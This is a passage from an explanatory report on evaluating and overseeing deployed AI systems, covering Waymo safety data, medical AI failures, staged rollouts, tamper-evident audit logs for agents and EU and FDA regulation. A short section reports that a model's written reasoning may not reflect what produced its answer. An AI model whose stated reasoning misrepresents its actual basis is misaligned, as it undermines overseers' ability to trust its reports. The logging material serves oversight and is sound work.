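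This supports Waymo's overall claim, but the results vary widely by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results don't contradict each other, because they use different outcomes, periods and adjustments. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may also explain IIHS's lower figure. A buyer or regulator in one city should ask for that city's result, on an outcome chosen in advance.

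Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of adding its cars to today's traffic, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims over about 25 million miles provide a partial answer. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment. The comparison with recent models addresses the objection that Waymo is competing against old cars, but not the objection about drunk drivers.

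Another objection is that many Waymo cars have nobody inside to injure. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones injured someone, and empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied. This is a good reply, because the airbag figures show about the same reduction as the injury figures. As a rough check, 44% of Jang's crashes with occupied driverless cars injured someone, about 1.6 times the 28% for all driverless crashes. If Waymo's injury crashes were 1.6 times as high, the reduction would still be about 72%.

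Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Waymo's mileage has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's minimum for a fleet with no deaths, but at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over that distance. Waymo counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and plans to report them separately once it has enough miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore gives little support to claims about safety on country roads or in snow.

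Mandatory crash reporting also leaves gaps in the evidence. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo reports mileage voluntarily, so nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates. Companies also write their own descriptions of each crash. Jang used a language model to predict from these descriptions which crashes people would report to the police. The model predicted that people wouldn't report 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

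### Driving past school buses

In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall of the software in 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company's chief safety officer also said Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The safety claim and the reason for the recall could both be true, because injury crash rates don't measure how often cars illegally pass school buses.

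Waymo designs its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. They hit nobody, so the crash count did not include these events.

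Even a collision would have been hard to detect in the crash totals. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 14 million over those seven weeks, and would normally have nine or ten injury crashes in that distance, so one more would look like chance. But all 3,067 cars ran the same faulty software, so the danger would have continued wherever one of them met a school bus. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but a software release can introduce the same fault across a whole fleet.

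When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it knew of a car that had driven around a bus near children who were getting off. It drew the opposite kind of inference from the fleet's mileage, judging that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo validated a fix and installed it in every affected car by 17 November. But on 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigator, reports that the car had stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the software alone might well have missed this failure, since the car stopped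 and requested help. The failure was in the larger system, which included the remote worker.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools closed for the summer during that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the offence. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on too early.

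A broad measure such as the injury rate can also combine crashes that have different implications for safety. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened another investigation, though Waymo reported only minor injuries. The injury rate counts this crash the same as a rear-end bump that leaves someone with a sore neck. The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, but a safety case also needs separate evidence about each serious hazard.

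### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Medicine has older examples of systems that performed worse in use than their developers' tests suggested. Epic, an American company that makes electronic health records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the paper examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

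Part of the gap probably arose because Epic had identified sepsis largely from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. But changing the alert threshold would not have raised the score of 0.63, because it summarises performance at every threshold.

A sepsis model can score well by using signs that a doctor has already ordered tests or antibiotics, but those predictions are no use as warnings. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that Epic's original sepsis model did about as well as guessing on predictions made before treatment began. By then Epic had released a revised version, with a new definition of sepsis and advice that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, so the original model's score is little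 evidence of how the revised version performs.

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had matched specialists on stored images but ran into practical problems in clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many nurses took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. Patients whose images were rejected could be sent to a specialist in another town, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong.

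The accuracy figures had been correct for images the system could grade, but they excluded patients for whom it gave no result. A clinic still has to decide how to handle those patients, so a buyer should count failures to produce a result as an outcome, as the MASAI researchers did.

Google and its Thai partners continued with the system. In a later study of about 7,650 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) found that it was 94.7% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who reviewed the images. In 2024 Google announced partnerships to provide six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. The problems in the first clinics were serious, but developers can find such problems in a small deployment and work on them before a large one.

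### Expanding in stages

The hospital group can do the same by adding clinics in stages of, say, three months and setting the conditions for each expansion in advance. If the true rate of serious errors in approved notes is one in 1,000, ten times the group's claim, expanding in stages limits how many notes with serious errors it files before it finds out.

| Stage | Share of consultations | Consultations | Bad records at one in 1,000 |
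|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 40% | 400,000 | 400 |
| Full use | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The conditions for moving on are called gates. The first gate might require that auditors find no more than four serious errors in 10,000 drafts and that clinicians catch at least 188 of 200 planted errors. These results would support the sub-claims in the group's assurance case with 95% confidence, if the sample resembles the clinics that come next.

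The group must also decide in advance what happens if the assistant fails. An assistant that makes serious errors in one draft in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of passing this audit. If the group allows three attempts, the chance rises to about 9%. A good assistant, with three serious errors per 10,000 drafts, would fail about 18% of the time. The group should therefore investigate any failure, and repeat the audit only after finding a cause or under a rule it has already written down.

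Clinics that volunteer to go first tend to be enthusiastic and may have better equipment, so their results will make the assistant look better than it would in other clinics. If the group chooses the order at random instead, the rollout also serves as a randomised trial. But a random first stage could easily miss a rare hazard. If 1% of consultations have an interpreter, the first stage includes only about 200 of them, while the group needs 3,000 error-free notes from such consultations to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. The group could add a few clinics where interpreters are common, or keep interpreted consultations out of the rollout until it has enough evidence.

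A deployment stage measured in miles may include very few school buses, however long it takes. Waymo, for example, deployed its August release broadly in mid-September and found the first known school-bus incident on 22 September.

Stop criteria should take effect as soon as they are met, even in the middle of a stage. The group might suspend the assistant everywhere if a note enters the wrong patient's record, and in a single clinic if clinicians there miss more than 30 of 200 planted errors. A named person on duty should be able to suspend it without calling a committee. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known incident to finish installing its fix. Austin's school district wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law. That would have removed much of the risk without shutting down the whole service.

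The group also has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the software or the way people use it that makes old evidence less reliable. Serious errors are too rare to show drift quickly. If auditors check 400 drafts a week and the rate of serious errors doubles from three to six per 10,000, they will find none in most weeks. Minor errors are common enough to reveal drift sooner. If 5% of drafts normally contain one, the auditors would expect about 20 a week and could investigate whenever they find 34 or more, a count that would rarely occur by chance. If the rate doubled to 10%, they would have roughly an 85% chance of noticing in the first week.

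If clinicians used to edit 40% of drafts and now edit 15%, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading them. Another planted-error test would help show which. The group should also track audio quality, the share of consultations with an interpreter, and the length of the notes, since these can change before anyone notices an error.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of drift in the Epic sepsis model. In April 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, the unmodified software raised so many spurious alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off.

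Incident reports can reveal hazards that no audit was designed to find, and the law requires some of these reports. Staff need an easy way to report near misses as well as harm. Reports should also come from pharmacists, patients and doctors at other hospitals, who are often better placed to spot a mistake than the clinicians who approved the notes. In Austin, the school buses carried their own cameras, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo.

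The group can estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing the reports with an audit. Suppose auditors check 100,000 approved notes and find ten serious errors, of which staff had reported two. If staff report about a fifth of serious errors, last month's 30 reports suggest about 150 errors. But with only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so a small rise or fall in reports is weak evidence that the number of errors has changed. A rise might even be a good sign if it follows a campaign to encourage reporting, because staff may be reporting a larger share of errors.

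Finally, the group needs a fallback in case a new version of the assistant is faulty. It might return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or have clinicians type notes again. It should rehearse both during the first stage. The supplier may no longer be able to run the old version if another company has withdrawn the language model behind it. Returning to an old version also doesn't correct notes clinicians have already approved, so someone must be able to find every note the faulty version drafted. Typing gets harder to restore as the rollout grows. If the group has shortened appointments because the assistant saves time, clinicians will no longer have time to write their own notes, and managers will be reluctant to switch the assistant off. The group could avoid this by keeping appointments at their old length until the assistant has passed the last gate.

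## Logs and audit trails

A log is any automatic record of events. It becomes an audit trail when an outsider can use it to reconstruct what the system did, what input it received, which version was running and under whose authority it acted. If a faulty version of the note-writing assistant runs at full scale for three days before anyone notices, it will have drafted about 33,000 notes, and the hospital group can find them only if it recorded which version wrote each one.

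*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an incident at a hypothetical health system. Months after clinicians start using a note-drafting assistant, the patient safety office finds a cluster of late follow-ups to abnormal test results, and the assistant had drafted many of the notes. The office needs to know which version of the assistant and which instructions were in use at each visit, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged, and who approved expanding its use beyond the first few users. In many organisations this information is scattered across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails.

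### What to record

Suppose a patient tells a doctor in the hospital group about a penicillin allergy, but the approved note lists no allergies. Nine days later a colleague prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a serious reaction. An investigator would need eight kinds of information.

| Field | Record in this case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The recording of the consultation | Did the patient mention the allergy? |
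| Model and prompt version | Version 4.1, with instruction set 12 | Which other notes are at risk? |
| Retrieved data | No allergy list received | What did the assistant have to work with? |
| Tool calls | A request for the allergy list, which timed out | Did a connected system fail? |
| Human approval | The doctor's identity and edits; approval after 4 seconds | Who accepted the draft, and could they have read it? |
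| Output | The draft, word for word | Did the error come from the assistant or the doctor? |
| Outcome | Note filed, amoxicillin prescribed, reaction reported | What harm followed? |
| Time | The time of every step, on one clock | What happened first? |

These records would show that the assistant requested the allergy list, got no reply and wrote "no known allergies" anyway. Without a record of the tool calls, the error would look like a transcription mistake, and the group might spend months improving the microphones, which would not fix it.

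The trail should also include decisions by people who never see the note. Ojewale and colleagues want managers to record approvals, temporary exemptions from normal controls, and formal statements such as "testing is complete". Each entry gives the person responsible, the reason and any limits. Software can then check that someone approved each version before its release to a clinic.

Even a detailed log may not settle a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that the record must also label events in legally relevant terms and show how they relate to each other. For example, a log may show that the assistant sent a file to a certain address. To find out whether health data left the group's control, an investigator must also know whether the file contained health data and whether another company runs the address. The time of an approval doesn't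 show whether the doctor had the authority and the opportunity to reject the draft. Janssen supports the argument by working through four such questions. A plan to test it on three panels of experts has been published, but no results have.

### A chain of three records

After a serious incident, someone may want to change the log. A healthcare group can keep the log in storage that blocks overwriting, but the group's own administrators usually control that storage, so a patient's lawyer would have to trust that they haven't altered the log.

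A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each record includes the previous record's hash, and its own hash covers its contents and that earlier hash.

A simple example reduces each of three records about the allergy note to one number, a time in seconds. The assistant wrote the draft in 31 seconds, the doctor approved it after 4 seconds, and the system filed it 55 seconds later. Each hash is the last three digits of the result when the record's number is added to the previous hash and the sum is multiplied by 37. The first record has no previous hash, so the calculation uses zero.

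| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 4 to 94 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft: 31 seconds | (0 + 31) × 37 = 1,147, so **147** | **147** |
| 2. Approval: 4 seconds | (147 + 4) × 37 = 5,587, so **587** | (147 + 94) × 37 = 8,917, so **917** |
| 3. Filing: 55 seconds | (587 + 55) × 37 = 23,754, so **754** | (917 + 55) × 37 = 35,964, so **964** |

If an administrator changes 4 seconds to 94 to make it look as if the doctor read the draft, the second record's contents give a hash of 917, which doesn't match the stored 587. If the administrator corrects that hash, the third record still contains the old one. The administrator therefore has to recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer moments. The chain is then consistent, and its last hash is 964.

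For this reason the group should regularly give its latest hash to someone it doesn't control. If that outsider holds 754, an auditor who recalculates the altered chain and gets 964 knows that somebody has changed a record. The outsider sees only the hash and learns nothing about the patient. But if the group sends a hash only once a night, an administrator can rewrite that day's records, about 11,000 consultations, before the hash is sent.

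The three-digit hash is easy to defeat, since changing 4 seconds to 1,004 still gives 587. Real systems often use SHA-256, a hash function with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same value.

Ojewale and colleagues have published a small open-source library that builds such a chain. It records events from the software that trains and runs a model, and managers can add their approvals from a command line. Auditors can recalculate the chain and filter the records by model or deployment. The library is a proof of concept, and the researchers didn't measure whether it helps investigators reach the right answer. The library also doesn't store the latest hash elsewhere, though their wider design allows for this.

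### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a fuller system and tested it. They designed it for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating other software. For each action the recorder stores:

- what the model proposed to do;
- which rules the software checked, and the result;
- whether a human approved the action, and who;
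- the command that actually ran;
- what changed as a result;
- the information the agent had used;
- the versions of the code;
- any other agent that had delegated the task.

Because the proposal and the command are separate, an investigator can see whether anything changed between them.

The recorder links each record to the one before it and groups the records into batches, typically of 100. It combines the hashes in each batch two at a time until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100 by revealing seven other hashes. The recorder then links the final hash to the previous batch's and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite.

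The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions and checked which layers of the design revealed it.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With hashes published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

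The chain alone missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. It also can't reveal that an operator keeps two versions of the log, since each version is internally consistent. The ten positions mainly confirm what the logic of the chain implies, and would be a very small sample for estimating an error rate.

The full system took about 48 microseconds to record a typical event and used 512 bytes to store it. If each of the hospital group's consultations produced ten events, the group would record 40 million events a year, which would take up about 20 gigabytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The group would pay about $920 a year on the first and $2.75 million on the second, though these fees fluctuate.

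The hospital group may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that organisations that can agree on a trusted outsider may find a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. The group and its supplier already have a contract, and they could name a timestamping service in it.

The labelled fields also made searching easier. A text search of a plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned just the correct one. But the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions themselves, and they compared the labelled fields with plain text, a weaker baseline than a commercial logging product. Across all their tests, only 38 events came from real agents.

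### Missing and false records

A hash chain protects records only once they are in it. If the assistant can file a note without passing through the recorder, the note will be missing from the chain, but the chain will still be intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder cannot guarantee completeness. One future solution they suggest is to run it on protected hardware that lets an outsider verify which code is running. As a simpler check, a hospital can compare the number of AI-drafted notes in its patient records with the number in the log each day.

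The chain also preserves false records. If a doctor leaves a computer unlocked and a colleague uses it to approve the draft, the log will show the doctor's name, not the colleague's. A digital signature that ties the approval to one person and one exact text would make this harder, unless the two share a password. Once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust new log entries.

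Records can also disappear without any wrongdoing. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a log that several programs could write to at once. The log lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Some other lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning. In the main test, where events arrived one at a time, the same log had captured everything.

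The hospital group's pilot could have misled it in the same way, because three clinics seldom approve notes at the same instant. At the two-writer rate, a year's log would lack about 386,000 of 4 million approvals. A hash chain might not reveal the gap, because the next record may link to the last one that survived. These percentages come from one program on one Windows computer, and a well-designed database should avoid the problem. Jing fixed the problem by making each program wait its turn and confirm that its record had reached the disk. Losses fell to zero in every repeated test, but writing took about 4.5 times as long. The group should test its own system this way at several times the expected load.

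Several organisations may hold parts of the trail. The supplier logs the draft, another company logs the request to its language model, and the hospital logs the approval. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when several agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. The hospital group would need every company to attach the same consultation number to its records and keep its clock accurate. Companies that won't share their logs could still share hashes and version numbers, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

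### A model's account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is weaker evidence than a record of the model's actions. A separate program records each action as it happens, and an investigator can check that record against other systems, such as the server that holds the allergy lists. The model itself writes the reasoning, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that a user's identity can shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

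Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder for more practical reasons. Reasoning varies in form between models and versions, it may contain private or commercially sensitive information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Where the hospital group can keep the reasoning, investigators may find useful leads in it, but they should confirm each one from other records.

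Even a complete record of actions shows only the order of events, not their cause, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. To test whether the missing allergy list caused the error, the group could run the recording through the same version of the system 100 times with the list and 100 times without it. If the allergy is missing from two of the drafts made with the list and 90 of those made without it, the missing list is fairly clearly the cause. This test works only if the supplier can still run that version.

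### The EU's rules and the unfinished standard

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. The hospital group is in England, but its supplier may have to comply if it also sells the assistant in the EU and the assistant is classed as high-risk.

The EU AI Act's logging rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

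Under the EU AI Act, providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Future of Life Institute, *Article 19*). Deployers have the same minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*). The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*).

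Six months is a short time for a hospital to keep logs, because an allergy missing from a patient's record may do no harm until the patient next needs an antibiotic, perhaps years later. Deployers are also required to keep only the logs they control, so the group's contract should specify who keeps the rest. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

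The Act doesn't specify hash chains or any other protection against tampering. It also defines no method for proving which version of a model ran, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). If the supplier's log lists version 4.1, the hospital has to trust that the entry is correct.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually provide more detail on what AI systems should be able to log and how to organise the information. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted that neither it nor a related European standard was finished. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), and the related standard for May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). A company buying a logging system now therefore can't ask for one that meets the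 final standards. If both are published on time, providers will have about six months to apply them before the first deadline.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A complete audit trail for the assistant would contain millions of private conversations, which would make it a target for thieves.

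It is hardest to decide how long to keep the recordings, because they are the only direct evidence of what a patient said and also the most intrusive data in the trail. Suppose the group deletes recordings after 30 days, except for a random 1% and any that relate to a reported problem. It would keep about 40,000 a year for audits, which is plenty for estimating common errors. But if a patient first complains after two months, there is a 99% chance that the recording has been deleted. The draft, the doctor's edits and the tool calls take up less space and reveal less, so the group could justify keeping them for longer.

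Erasing a record from an ordinary hash chain makes the chain fail its next check. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping only hashes and basic details in the chain and storing each event's content separately, encrypted with its own key. The operator can show an auditor three events out of 1,000 by handing over three keys, and can make an event unreadable by destroying its key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who holds the batch key can recreate an event key that the operator has destroyed. To erase one event, the operator therefore has to encrypt the batch's other events again and then destroy the batch key as well. The batch keys come from a single master key, so anyone who holds the master key can recreate a destroyed batch key. A hospital would do better to give each consultation its own random key.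 Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the law on erasure. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining details reveal. A hash can also reveal what a record contains. If the record contains only "penicillin allergy: yes" or "penicillin allergy: no", anyone can hash both and see which matches, unless the software adds random characters before hashing.

The trail also contains data about staff. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to legitimise surveillance of workers. If managers rank doctors by how long they spend on each draft, doctors may leave drafts open while they do something else, and reading time will stop being useful evidence.

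### From 2,000 consultations to 40 million events

In the pilot, one person could review the records of all 2,000 consultations by hand. At five minutes each, this would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Reviewing four million would take about 200 people working for a year, so at scale the group has to choose which records people read.

The group should choose some records at random, to estimate how often things go wrong, and others because of warning signs, such as a failed tool call or an approval within five seconds. The second set will contain more errors but can't be used to estimate the overall rate. Surapani and colleagues also suggest recording less, with full detail for risky actions and summaries for the rest. This saves money, but the allergy consultation would have looked routine until the patient reacted, so only a summary of the earlier steps would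 have been kept. Text records are cheap enough for the group to keep all eight fields for every note and save space on recordings. At ten minutes each and modest sound quality, a year's recordings would fill nearly 10 terabytes, almost 500 times as much as the event records.

Searching also takes longer as the log grows. In Jing's tests, finding the oldest record among 50,000 took about 0.7 seconds because the program read through the whole log. If search time grew in proportion to the number of records, the same search among 40 million would take about nine minutes. Reading backwards from the end cut the search for a recent record from 164 milliseconds to less than one, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. The group needs an index so that staff can directly find every note from version 4.1 or every consultation on a given day.

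Perhaps three people needed access to the log during the pilot, but once the whole group uses the system, support engineers, auditors, managers and lawyers will all ask for it. Most of them need only part of it, so the group should limit access by role, require a reason for opening a recording, and log each time someone opens one.

The group can test all of this before an incident. Every few months, someone outside the project could pick 20 old notes at random and ask staff to reconstruct each one within a day, from the recording or its deletion record to the final approval. Even if staff reconstruct all 20, the trail could be incomplete for up to 14% of notes, at 95% confidence. A failure is more informative because it shows a specific gap to fix.

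## Submissions to product regulators

Product regulators want evidence before anyone sells a system or uses it on the public, whereas good logs let the hospital group explain a bad note after the event. A company selling recruitment software in the EU, a maker of medical software in the United States, an NHS hospital and a robotaxi operator must all put this evidence in writing. Depending on the case, the reader may be a government agency, a private testing body or only the organisation's own staff.

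| Regime | What goes into the submission | Who checks it before use | After release | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical file, quality system, signed declaration | Usually the provider itself; an outside body for some biometric systems | The provider monitors performance and reports serious incidents | New assessment for a substantial change, unless the provider planned it in the original file |
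| US medical devices | An application, usually comparing the device with one already on sale | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The maker reports injuries and malfunctions | New application for a significant change, unless the FDA has approved a plan for it |
| NHS digital tools | One safety case from the supplier and one from the hospital | Each organisation's own clinical safety officer | Both keep reviewing hazards and incidents | Both revise their safety cases |
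| Driverless vehicles | Safety case, test results, evidence of safety management | A vehicle regulator, in most places | The company reports crashes and other incidents | In California, major changes such as new operating areas go back to the regulator |

### Self-assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. The second is AI that serves a safety function in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Before selling either kind, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements.

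A company whose software ranks job applicants, for example, first compiles a technical file describing the software's purpose and design, training data, test results, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that cover design, testing, data handling and incidents and set out which staff are responsible for what.

The company itself then checks both against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this "internal control" applies to every use in Annex III except biometrics and involves no outside body. If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers the system in an EU database. Once the software is on sale, the company must keep the automatic logs it controls, follow a written plan for monitoring performance,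 and report any serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can face a stricter check. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality system and technical file, then continues to monitor the quality system.

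Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Any provider that follows one can presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment, which also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028.

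Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing. One of them, on logging, is planned for publication in May 2027. If others are not published by December 2027, the recruitment company will have to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a facial recognition company may have to hire a notified body. The duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market by the new dates until their design changes significantly, so companies have some reason to release systems early and then change them little.

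The CE mark on recruitment software reflects the seller's own judgement that the product complies with the law. It still has some value to a buyer, because an authority can demand the technical file and can fine a company that supplies misleading information up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The buyer has no right to see that file but is entitled to instructions for use, which must include accuracy figures and known risks. It would do well to ask how the seller obtained those figures and which people the software was tested on.

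Updates complicate any assessment of this kind. VDE, a German engineering and certification association, says that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider determined the change in advance and documented it. The recruitment company could state in its first file that it will retrain the model every quarter on new job adverts, and describe the tests each new version must pass. Because the company also assesses that file itself, no one outside it ever has to check whether the tests are hard enough.

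### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, the FDA examines most AI medical devices before their makers can sell them. The usual route is the 510(k). The maker names a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. This means that the new device has the same intended use, and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety question or make it less safe or effective. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

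Comparison makes the FDA's work manageable, because a company that sells the fortieth program for spotting a collapsed lung does not have to prove from scratch that such programs are useful. It also means that a clearance is only as good as the device at the other end of the comparison. Suppose the FDA accepts a program that finds one percentage point fewer tumours than its predicate, because so small a difference could be chance. If five makers in a row do this, each using the last one's program as its predicate, the newest program finds five points fewer than the original, although every comparison looked acceptable. (These numbers are invented.)

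Clearance also doesn't guarantee that people outside the FDA can learn much about a device. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Some of the makers may have given the FDA results that they never published, but a hospital can't weigh unpublished results. The silent trial of the kidney model showed how far a good score on stored images can fall on live ones.

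Recalls give a rough indication of how devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation. This is consistent with companies discovering faults in use that a trial would have shown earlier, but it doesn't prove it, because people also have more chances to notice faults in widely used devices, and a recall can be as minor as a software patch. The 6% will probably rise, since many of the 950 devices were new.

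### Agreeing to updates in advance

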